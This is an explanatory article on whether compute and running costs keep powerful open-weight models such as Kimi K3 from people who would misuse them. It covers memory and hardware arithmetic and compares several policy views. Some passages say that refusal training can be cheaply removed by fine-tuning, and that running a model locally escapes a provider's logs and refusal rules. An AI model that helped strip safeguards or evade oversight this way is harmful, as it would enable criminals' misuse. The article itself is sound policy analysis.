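# Inference compute and running costs as barriers to the use of open-weight AI models

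## What remains to be paid for once weights are public

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The model itself is free or nearly free, but users must pay for the computing, which is expensive for the largest models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published one of the biggest so far, Kimi K3, and the simplest way to run it requires a server with eight high-end data-centre processors. People who work on AI policy disagree about how far such costs keep a powerful open-weight model away from people who would use it to do harm.

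### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, together with a fixed procedure for combining them. Most of the parameters are weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in the layered network that processes the model's input. During training, an algorithm runs the network on vast numbers of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads finished weights gets the result of that development without paying for it.

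Inference is the running of a trained model to produce output. It happens every time somebody uses the model, so its cost continues after training ends. Models take in and produce text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. Inference usually runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Each GPU has its own fast memory, which limits how large a model it can hold.

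Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts design saves a lot of computation but very little memory. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a copy of the model's data sheet on a site that hosts models for download, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any single token. Most of the parameters sit in 896 groups, called experts, and the network selects 16 of them for each token. The computation for one token therefore involves less than 4 per cent of the model. The next token may need different experts, though, so a machine has to keep all of them in memory to run the model at full speed.

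### What the download contains

Moonshot AI licenses Kimi K3's weights, configuration files, inference and training code, and documentation free of charge and without warranty. People who run the model privately pay Moonshot nothing, but a company that sells access to it needs a separate agreement once its group's revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months.

Training data is missing from that list, as it is from most open-weight releases, but nobody needs it to run the model. The more important omission is a finished product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which puts several models behind a chat window and connects them to the web and other applications. Systems often also include filters that block harmful requests or answers. People who download only the weights don't get the chat window or the connections, and the filters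 don't restrict them.

### What the user has to supply

The first requirement is a machine that can hold the model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running large models, recommends running Kimi K3 on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs or eight AMD MI355X GPUs. The model "can barely fit" in a single server with eight B300s, and it needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. Users need not own this hardware, since inference can run on a local machine or on computing bought from a cloud service, as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, pointed out.

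Users must also pay for computing time. On sixteen of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, vLLM's engineers got 118 tokens per second for a single user, and 370 when they added a small helper model that drafts several tokens ahead for the large one to check. At those speeds, a thousand-token answer takes about three to nine seconds on very expensive hardware. That is trivial for one question, but an agentic run, a long session in which a model plans, uses tools and reacts to the results over many steps, can consume tens of millions of tokens.

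Serving software loads the weights, spreads them over the GPUs and manages memory while requests come in. Two such programs, vLLM and SGLang, are free, but both need work before they can handle a new type of model. Kimi K3 departs from the standard design in several ways, and vLLM's engineers had to redesign part of the program's memory management to serve it efficiently. They did this work in advance and released it for free on the day the weights came out, so ordinary users did not have to do it themselves.

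To carry out longer tasks, a model that only receives and returns text needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop for taking repeated steps. Moonshot recommends its own scaffold, Kimi Code, but users have alternatives. The company reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a programming test, with Kimi Code and 67.3 with another scaffold.

The skill needed to set up a model is harder to price. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), the program's set-up recipe for the model, rates the job "hard". *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account of one installation, describes running the model on two servers with eight of Nvidia's older H200 GPUs each, a set-up for which there was little official guidance. SGLang worked, but the version of vLLM made for Kimi K3 failed because of a memory bug while the weights were loading. Finding this out takes time and some knowledge of how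 such systems fail. The user published the settings that worked, so others with the same machines can copy them. A lack of such know-how therefore probably holds people back most in the first weeks after a release.

### Entry cost and run cost

These expenses are either entry costs or run costs. The price of a server is an entry cost, which the buyer pays before generating any tokens and which stays the same however much the server is used. Run costs grow with every task. A user who cannot afford a server can rent GPUs by the hour or use hosted inference, in which a company runs the model on its own servers and charges by the token.

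If *E* is the entry cost and *r* the cost of one attempt at a task, then *n* attempts cost *E* + *nr*. Hard tasks often fail, so the number of attempts matters. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average and should expect to spend

*E* + *r*/*p*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published estimates of *r*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested models on attacks against simulated computer networks, with up to 100 million tokens per run. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices for hosted inference, but AISI used other providers, so its actual bills may have differed.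 At $46 a run, a task with a hypothetical success rate of one in twenty would cost an average of $920 per success. With hosted inference, *E* is close to zero for the user because the hosting company has bought the machines and spreads their price over all its customers.

The formula also implies that spending more on further attempts doesn't help if a model cannot perform the next step, because *p* is then zero. On a 32-step attack that AISI uses as a test, GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with a strong closed model as far as step 11 and then stalled.

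*r* is also not a fixed property of a model. Developers can get better results from the same model by using more computation on each task, which is known as inference scaling. Kimi K3 has three settings for how long it reasons before it answers, and all of Moonshot's published scores for it come from the highest. Anyone who wants the abilities described in the announcement has to pay to run the model at that setting.

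### Why the bill matters for safety

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use its model, block dangerous requests, ban customers and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control because nobody can recall the copies. The published weights still include the effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but according to AISI someone who holds the weights can often reverse this training easily. The model will then follow instructions from anyone, including criminals.

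Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that casual misusers may struggle to find another copy of a model after a hosting site takes it down. They are concerned about highly motivated people, whom neither obstacle will stop.

Once a model's weights are public, the price of computing may be the main obstacle left for some people. Supporters of open weights tend to cite that price as a sign that the models are cheap. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". In the same statement, Anthropic also opposed a ban on open weights and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, partly because open ones are hard to guard or monitor. The question is becoming more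 pressing as open models improve. AISI put the best of them four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

Running costs are a safeguard that needs no enforcement and can't be removed by altering the weights. But they apply to all users, and may well burden a university in a poor country more than a criminal gang. NTIA noted in 2024 that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a government has an operator it can approach.

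### Easy nukes

People worried about who could afford dangerous technologies before open-weight models existed. The best-known statement of this worry is a thought experiment about the atomic bomb in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He argues that secrecy would eventually have failed, because other scientists would have discovered the method, and that no government could have collected all the glass and metal. He concludes that many cities would have been destroyed by extortionists, nihilists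 and people who merely wanted to see what would happen.

Bostrom supposes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause destruction on this scale, whether from hatred, delusion or a plan for extortion. The argument needs only a few such people, because if enough people have the means, some will almost certainly use it. He calls those who would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them "the apocalyptic residual". A Type-1 vulnerability, in his terms, arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that this group makes devastation extremely likely. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. His wider hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make such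 devastation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at policing individuals or governing itself globally. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His comparison of two kinds of weapon is the part most useful for thinking about running costs. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. The effort is the same in both cases, so whether a given cost is a sufficient barrier depends on the harm it has to prevent. A barrier high enough against fraud or vandalism may be much too low against a pandemic, which a single successful attempt could cause.

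In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing this for guns, germs or computer hacking, and he warned against building policy on extreme cases. His request for evidence is fair, but it concerns how much danger there is and doesn't address how well running costs could limit it.

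The need to obtain uranium was a very effective barrier to building nuclear weapons. GPUs seem a weaker barrier to using open-weight models, because they are ordinary commercial goods that can be rented by the hour. But someone with a model, unlike someone with a bomb, may still need materials, a laboratory or access to somebody's network to cause harm, and must first get useful work out of the model. How much protection running costs give therefore depends on who can load the model, who can pay for the runs, and who can make it work.

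## Three views on how much running costs protect

Most discussion of running costs as a safeguard appears in work on other subjects, such as a framework for managing risk, a talk about release policy, a podcast on business competition and an open letter to Washington. The views fall roughly into three groups. Some people think costs still keep nearly everyone from using the largest models, while others think that barrier has mostly gone. A third group thinks costs limit how much anyone can do with a model but may do little to stop someone who needs only a few good answers from it.

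### Costs still keep most people out

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers on how to judge and reduce the risks of publishing weights. Its authors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and at Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They write that misuse takes less effort when a model is cheap to run, but that the largest models take a great deal of computing and skill to serve and fine-tune. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, is a common way to remove a model's refusals. They conclude that the risk from frontier open-weight models, those close to the most capable of their time, is "concentrated among well-resourced actors".

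The full argument needs more than they wrote down:

1. Weights are useful only to people who can run the model, and the largest models demand hardware and skill that few people have.
2. The abilities that could do the gravest harm appear first in the largest models.
3. Most people who want to do harm have little money and little technical skill.

If all three premises hold, publishing a frontier model's weights mainly helps attackers who were already strong. Tse and colleagues state only the first premise explicitly. The second is plausible when an ability is new, but smaller models may later gain it. The third is plausible for lone individuals but false for governments and large criminal groups.

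The paper sorts people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Ordinary users leave the weights unchanged and rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Skilled developers have one server and public tools such as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors match the model developer's own team in expertise, private data, money and compute. Kimi K3 barely fits on a single server, so it would be at the upper limit of what a skilled developer could use.

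Tse and colleagues consider what one tier can pass to another more important than what any tier can do alone. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users avoid the cost of fine-tuning but must still pay to run the model, since a modified copy of Kimi K3 takes up as much memory as the original. This remaining barrier mostly disappears if a company hosts the modified copy.

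The paper recommends judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, rather than relying on running costs to prevent misuse. It also recommends stricter limits on dangerous abilities than for closed models. Z.AI had vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI publishes large models, so it has an interest in the finding that few people could misuse them, but its handling of GLM-5.3 suggests that it didn't expect running costs to replace safety testing.

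*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) supports the first premise by distinguishing available models from accessible ones. A model is available if anyone may download it, and accessible if people have the means to use it. The paper divides those means into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and software) and utility (whether the model works in the user's language, for example). One of the best open models in early 2025 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By the paper's calculation, a user needed at least eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to load it with 8 bits per parameter, and twelve to run it at its original 16 bits with the longest permitted input. The GPUs alone cost about $200,000 in the first case and $300,000 in the second. Full fine-tuning took 3.25 terabytes of memory, four times as much as the 16-bit weights, so retraining the model cost an attacker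 much more than running it.

Irene Solaiman, the lead author and head of global policy at Hugging Face, said in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk about the paper, that high costs mean fewer researchers can use a large open model, "but also fewer harmful actors can use it". She also gave an example of easy access helping a harmful actor. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025 had worked on his plan with ChatGPT, a closed system, which she attributed to its easy interface. For someone without technical skills, a chat window is far more accessible than a model that is free to download but needs $200,000 worth of GPUs.

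Solaiman and colleagues write that the expense of large or high-quality outputs can discourage malicious users, but that it is unfair to everyone else who can't pay. They add that people can get around this barrier by renting cloud servers, using the free credits that cloud companies give new customers, or quantizing the model, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory.

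Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar point about business. In a July 2025 podcast interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he called open source a "red herring" because somebody still has to host a big model in the cloud and make it run fast. He answered "It's not free" when the interviewer suggested that open models were free and cheap to run.

He was explaining why open models didn't threaten Anthropic's sales, and his point applies less well to misuse. If cloud companies host the model, their customers need no hardware of their own, so the difficulty he described keeps attackers out only if the hosts refuse to serve them. He also predicted in the interview that the price of any given level of ability would fall, while the price of the very best models would probably stay about the same. If he is right, high costs protect people from each new ability only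 until it becomes cheap.

In August 2026, Amodei applied the argument to power in a post on X, which Ma (2026) covered in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power and that open weights are far from a sufficient remedy because they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", meaning the leading developers and perhaps hardware makers. This kind of power depends on having more compute than one's rivals, but the ability to do harm may not. A person with a tiny fraction of OpenAI's chips has no influence over the industry but could still have enough for one attack.

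Amodei has a commercial interest here, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains if customers regard open ones as expensive and awkward. When Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter in favour of open weights in July 2026, *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) described Anthropic as alone in defending the business model on which all three companies still depend. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks responded to the August post by saying that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". These are good reasons to check what Amodei says about hardware. He seems to be right on that narrow point, since vLLM's developers, who want people to run open models, describe Kimi K3 in much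 the same way.

Amodei accepts that big models are costly to run, but he doesn't infer from this that open weights are safe or treat the cost as a substitute for safety tests. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, he ranked cyber and biological attacks with powerful models second among his worries, behind authoritarian governments with superior AI. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise.

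### The barrier has largely gone

In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review of security threats from generative AI, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that the "resource barrier has collapsed" because people can download open weights, run models on consumer computers, and buy hosted inference. In their view, these together put the best generative models within reach of almost any motivated individual.

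Some people argue that running costs deter only those who aren't trying very hard. They point out that everyone can get the weights, and that people can run a small or compressed model on an ordinary computer or pay a host to run a large one. On this view, a motivated person can always find an affordable way to use a capable model, because engineers keep making both options cheaper.

Those who think running costs offer little protection can cite Meta's March 2025 report that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba range from fewer than a billion parameters to mixture-of-experts models of frontier size, so most machines can run at least one of them. For people who buy inference instead, OpenAI was charging $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 and $0.75 for a smaller version. Someone who runs a model at home also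 avoids a cloud provider's refusal rules and usage logs, and leaves no account for investigators to trace.

Zhang and colleagues connect low costs most closely with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Attackers used to have to choose between sending everyone the same email and researching each victim by hand. With a model, they can research thousands of people and write to each one individually for very little money. Defenders still have to pay for monitoring, training and repairs.

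This is good evidence about phishing and weaker evidence about the largest open models. OpenAI's prices are for closed models, which it can police. The examples also involve short texts, whereas a long agentic run uses far more tokens. The three routes also differ in what they offer. A home computer gives privacy, but most people's can run only a small model. Hosted inference gives access to a large model, but the host may see what the customer asks for. An attacker who needs both privacy and one of the largest models still has to find a machine that can hold it.

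Gomes (2026) makes the claim more cautiously in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, writing that the assumption that only large organisations with powerful computers have meaningful access to open-weight models "is eroding". He points to Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that let people run quantized models on home computers, and to the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, whose smaller models came with official instructions and quantized versions for local use. He also cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The experiment covered Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are small or old by current standards, but it suggests that removing refusals takes little data and money once someone has a machine or a paid service for fine-tuning.

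Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also describes how unequal this access is. He cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. In most countries, he writes, organisations must choose between running limited models on conventional servers and sending their data to a foreign provider. He values open weights because poorer countries can download the smaller models and adapt them. His evidence therefore supports the claim that running costs no longer protect against small models, but it suggests that they still protect against the largest ones, at least for people who want to run them on local machines.

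Many technology companies make a similar factual claim about costs and see the lower costs as a benefit. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), states that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. It recommends using frontier models only for problems that need them and cheaper, specialised ones everywhere else.

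The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They never suggest that running costs will hold attackers back. That would be hard to argue, since a criminal group can also afford a price that a small university can. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei replies that he doubts broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology.

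Yet the companies also ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which would hardly be necessary if everyone could already run these models. Many of them would profit from such a policy, since Nvidia and AMD make GPUs and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent them out. Their incentive to present open models as easy to use is as strong as Anthropic's incentive to present them as difficult.

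### Costs limit how much people can do

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, starts from a change in how developers improve their models. For years they mainly scaled up pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's charts showed o1's score on a hard mathematics test rising with both further training and more computing per question. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, cites an estimate that ten times more inference can improve results as much as three to ten times more pre-training. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten.

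Extra inference, unlike extra pre-training, ties up chips on every task. If a stock of chips supplies *C* units of computing a day and each task takes *c* units, the chips can complete

*N* = *C*/*c*

tasks a day. When *c* rises a hundredfold, *N* falls to a hundredth. Ord applies this to an estimate by Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If developers reach the same level of ability through 100 times more inference per task, those chips can run only 1 per cent as many copies, which means tens of thousands where there would have been millions. The loss can also take the form of speed, with each copy working a hundred times more slowly.

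Ord concludes from this that the first AI systems to match people at a job may cost more than the people do, which would delay their effect on the economy. He also concludes that stolen weights would be worth somewhat less, because the thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which would make up most of the bill at scale. An open model that needs vast amounts of inference to perform well would likewise be less attractive to users than an equally able model that needs little, and less worrying as a way of spreading dangerous abilities.

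This holds for people who want to use a model on a large scale. Someone who needs only a few excellent answers can spend heavily on each one. Ord's example is a person seeking the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling may help such a person, because more models, including weaker ones, can reach the necessary level if the user spends enough on each question. Ord therefore expects open weights to become somewhat less important overall and certain risks of misuse to rise.

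Ord added this exception during 2025. In his February essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he argued that heavy inference costs would make open-weight models less dangerous, but did not include the exception. He mentioned that someone might use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a few important tasks, but only as a problem for laws that target models based on how much computing was used to train them. By October he had connected the same possibility with weapons and open weights.

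The essay also contains a rule of thumb for how far extra inference can lift a weaker model:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 times the usual inference is an increase of four orders of magnitude. This has the same effect as increasing training compute by 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations should then perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸, close to the 10²⁷ in Ord's own example. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. An open model well below that threshold could, on a few tasks, perform like one far above it. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, because the benefit of inference varies from task to task.

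Many methods also reach a plateau, where more computing brings no improvement. Ord notes that breaking through a plateau takes research and engineering, which an attacker with only money can't get by buying more tokens. But the plateaus are moving higher. OpenAI showed that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

According to Ord, inference helps most where answers can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and where the task would take people a long time. Hacking fits this description well, since an attacker soon finds out whether a break-in has worked. Biological weapons, Ord's own example, fit it less well. A model can produce a thousand plans for growing a virus, but finding out which would work requires a laboratory. The few-answers exception may therefore be stronger for hacking than for biology, at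 least while models can't check biological plans in some other way.

Inference scaling lets richer users buy better answers, whereas under the older way of improving models, everyone who used the same model got much the same quality. Ord observes that OpenAI already charged ten times more for access to its most inference-heavy versions. This partly agrees with what Tse and colleagues say about well-resourced actors, although the advantage now comes from paying for longer runs as well as from owning a big machine.

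Training usually has to take place in one giant data centre, but inference doesn't, so many more companies can supply it. Ord therefore expects customer checks, data centre monitoring and chip export limits to become less effective at controlling who uses AI. Running costs might then rise while it became easier to buy computing from a supplier that doesn't check its customers.

All of this assumes that users pay for the extra inference when they run the model. Developers may use it during training instead. They can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The finished program reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through thousands of possible moves, far above the best human players, who are rated in the low 3,000s. Without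 search it still reached 3,055, the level of a professional. Ord considers it unclear whether the method will work as well for language models. If it does, anyone who downloads the weights will benefit from reasoning that the developer has already paid for, and running costs will protect less than Ord's main argument implies.

His argument also extends the formula *E* + *r*/*p*, the expected cost of one success at a price of *r* per attempt. An attacker who needs *m* successes should expect to spend

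*E* + *mr*/*p*.

Suppose the entry cost *E* is negligible and each success costs $1,000 on average, so that 10,000 successes cost $10 million. Phishing takes many messages, but *r* is tiny for each, so the total stays low. A plot to obtain a weapon may need costly runs but only a few successes, so the total may again be low. Running costs should protect most against harms that require many successes at a substantial price each, such as breaking into thousands of well-defended companies. They offer little protection against the pathogen in Bostrom's comparison.

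### Facts that would decide between the views

Some of the disagreement is about which harms to consider. Zhang and colleagues mostly discuss fraud, while Ord's exception is about weapons. The rest is about six factual questions.

1. How much does a machine that can hold the largest open models cost, and will a cheaper and slower one do? The conclusion of Tse and colleagues depends on a price far beyond the means of most individuals.
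2. Does a quantized model keep its dangerous abilities? If it loses them, home computers matter much less than Zhang and colleagues and Gomes suppose.
3. What does a long agentic run cost, how often does it succeed, and how much skill does the scaffold require? Ord's limit on the scale of misuse is a real obstacle only if runs are expensive compared with what attackers can earn or raise.
4. Can anyone with a payment card rent GPUs or buy hosted inference, or do the companies notice attackers and refuse them? Renting removes most of the entry cost, and with it much of the case for a high barrier, unless the companies act as a check.
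5. How quickly do running costs fall? If the price of a given ability drops steeply within a year, the people who think costs protect and the people who think they don't may both be right, a few months apart.
6. How many more people could cause serious harm when the price of an attempt falls from, say, $100,000 to $1,000? The answer depends on how many people have that much money, and on how many of them have both the skill and the wish to do it.

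## Whether an individual can load the largest open models

Tse and colleagues' case for high entry costs depends first on memory. To produce each token, a processor must fetch the model's weights again and multiply a long series of numbers by them. A GPU's own memory delivers the weights quickly, a computer's ordinary memory more slowly, and a disk more slowly still. Someone who can't fit a model into fast memory can still run it, but may wait a long time for an answer.

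### How much memory the weights need

If a model has *P* parameters and each takes up *b* bits, the weights occupy

*M* = *P* × *b* / 8

bytes, since a byte is eight bits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, 2.8 TB at 8 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and a typical new laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. For Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, the formula gives 2.2 TB at 16 bits, 1.1 TB at 8 bits and 550 GB at 4 bits. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the actual sizes as 2.22 TB, 1.17 TB and 626 GB. Part of the excess in the 4-bit version comes from its number format, MXFP4, which Kimi K3 also uses. Every group of 32 weights in this format shares an 8-bit scale factor, according to the technical notes for *Kimi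 K2.6 MXFP4*, a compressed version of an earlier Kimi model. The scale factor adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Developers also tend to leave some parts of a model at higher precision.

At 4.25 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 should take up 1.49 TB. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the published files at 1,560.94 GB, and AMD (2026) gives the same figure, rounded.

Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face gives the same parameter count and lists the weights as MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Moonshot trained the model for this precision from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the 4-bit version is the normal one and the 5.6 TB figure is only theoretical. Home users therefore gain less from compression. They could reduce the memory needed for an older model released at 16 bits by three quarters by compressing it to 4 bits. To save any memory with Kimi K3, they have to go below 4 bits, which may reduce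 the model's ability.

### The memory that grows with the text

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. For every earlier token, a conventional attention layer needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Recomputing them at each step would waste a great deal of work, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, whose size in bytes is

*K* = 2 × *L* × *H* × *d* × *s* × *T*.

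Here *L* is the number of layers that keep a cache, *H* the number of key-value heads (units that work in parallel within a layer), *d* the length of each list, *s* the bytes per number and *T* the number of tokens. The factor of 2 counts both the key and the value.

A hypothetical model with 93 layers and eight key-value heads, whose keys and values are each lists of 128 numbers stored at 2 bytes per number, would use about 0.38 MB of memory for each token. A page of text would need very little memory, but a context of about a million tokens, Kimi K3's maximum, would need 400 GB on top of the weights.

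Kimi K3 also has 93 layers, but 69 of them use Kimi Delta Attention. According to vLLM's (2026) preview of its support for the model, these layers update a running summary, which stays the same size however long the text gets, instead of keeping a key and value for every token. Only the other 24 layers have a cache that grows. In the imaginary model, that change alone would cut the 400 GB to about 100 GB. Each layer's summary takes up about as much memory as a growing layer's cache for a few thousand tokens, according to vLLM, so the design saves memory in long agentic sessions but little or none in short chats.

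All users of a server share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. A company with hundreds of simultaneous customers therefore needs much more memory for caches than someone running the model alone. For that person, the 1.56 TB of weights accounts for nearly all of the memory needed.

### Machines that can hold the weights

A server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, at 141 GB each, has 1.13 TB of GPU memory. Kimi K3's weights would fit only if compressed to about 3.2 bits per parameter, and that would leave no room for a cache. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed copy of the model, stores the experts at 2.5 bits so that it fits on one such server with a context of about 700,000 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with about a trillion parameters, can run on eight H200s in its standard 4-bit release, according to vLLM's set-up recipe, *Kimi K2 Thinking*.

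Eight of the newer B200s, with up to 192 GB of memory each, have 1.54 TB in total. That is slightly too little, which explains why vLLM's engineers ask for sixteen. Eight B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs, with 288 GB each, have 2.3 TB. The weights take up about two thirds of that, leaving the rest for the cache and intermediate results.

Official advice on hardware for Kimi K3 varies widely. The model card gives no minimum, though the copy cited here, from a section of Hugging Face for Dell's customers, lists a Dell server with B300s as compatible. vLLM's recipe specifies at least eight GB300s, or eight MI355Xs or MI350Xs. Nvidia's deployment guide lists 32 H200s for one set-up, and Moonshot recommended 64 or more processors when it announced the model. These larger numbers are for companies that want to serve many customers efficiently, so an individual can ignore them. Hyperstack ran the model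 with its full million-token context on 32 H100s, an older GPU with 80 GB of memory that was not on the list of supported hardware.

Most people cannot afford even the smallest of these set-ups. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of eight H100s at about $200,000 in early 2025, not including the rest of the server. Eight B300s, which are newer and have more than three times as much memory each, probably cost much more.

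Desktop machines are cheaper. TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but* compares several for running large models. Apple's Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory starts at $22,299, and Nvidia's DGX Station, with 748 GB of total memory, costs almost $91,100. Neither can hold Kimi K3 at its native precision. AMD's Threadripper Halo Station could hold it, with up to 2.6 TB, but it won't be available until 2027, and a complete machine may cost about $150,000, according to industry estimates.

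The table applies these prices to open models from 2026, with a hypothetical 50-billion-parameter model at the small end. Mistral released Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). A week later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it the same total and active parameter counts as Kimi K3, so it should need the same memory at the same precision. A dash marks an unconfirmed figure.

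| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at about 4 bits | Cheapest single machine compared here that holds them in memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary small model | 50 billion | 50 billion | 27 GB | PC with one 32 GB graphics card | A few thousand dollars |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | At least 530 GB | DGX Station | $91,100 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | – | At least 530 GB | DGX Station | $91,100 |
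| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | – | 626 GB | DGX Station | $91,100 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB | Server with eight B300s or MI355Xs | Probably well over $200,000 |

Slightly reducing a model's precision can let it fit on a much cheaper machine. Kimi K2.6 is slightly too large for the Mac Studio at 4.25 bits per parameter, but at 3.5 bits it would take about 440 GB and fit. An individual could then load a trillion-parameter model on a machine that costs about $22,000. Four Mac Studios would have enough memory for Kimi K3 and cost about $89,000, but the owner would have to link them and split the model between them.

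### Why speed depends on memory bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data that a processor can read from memory per second. When a model writes for one user, the processor usually spends more time waiting for weights than calculating with them. If *B* is the bandwidth in bytes per second, *A* the number of active parameters and *b* the bits per parameter, then

tokens per second ≤ *B* / (*A* × *b* / 8).

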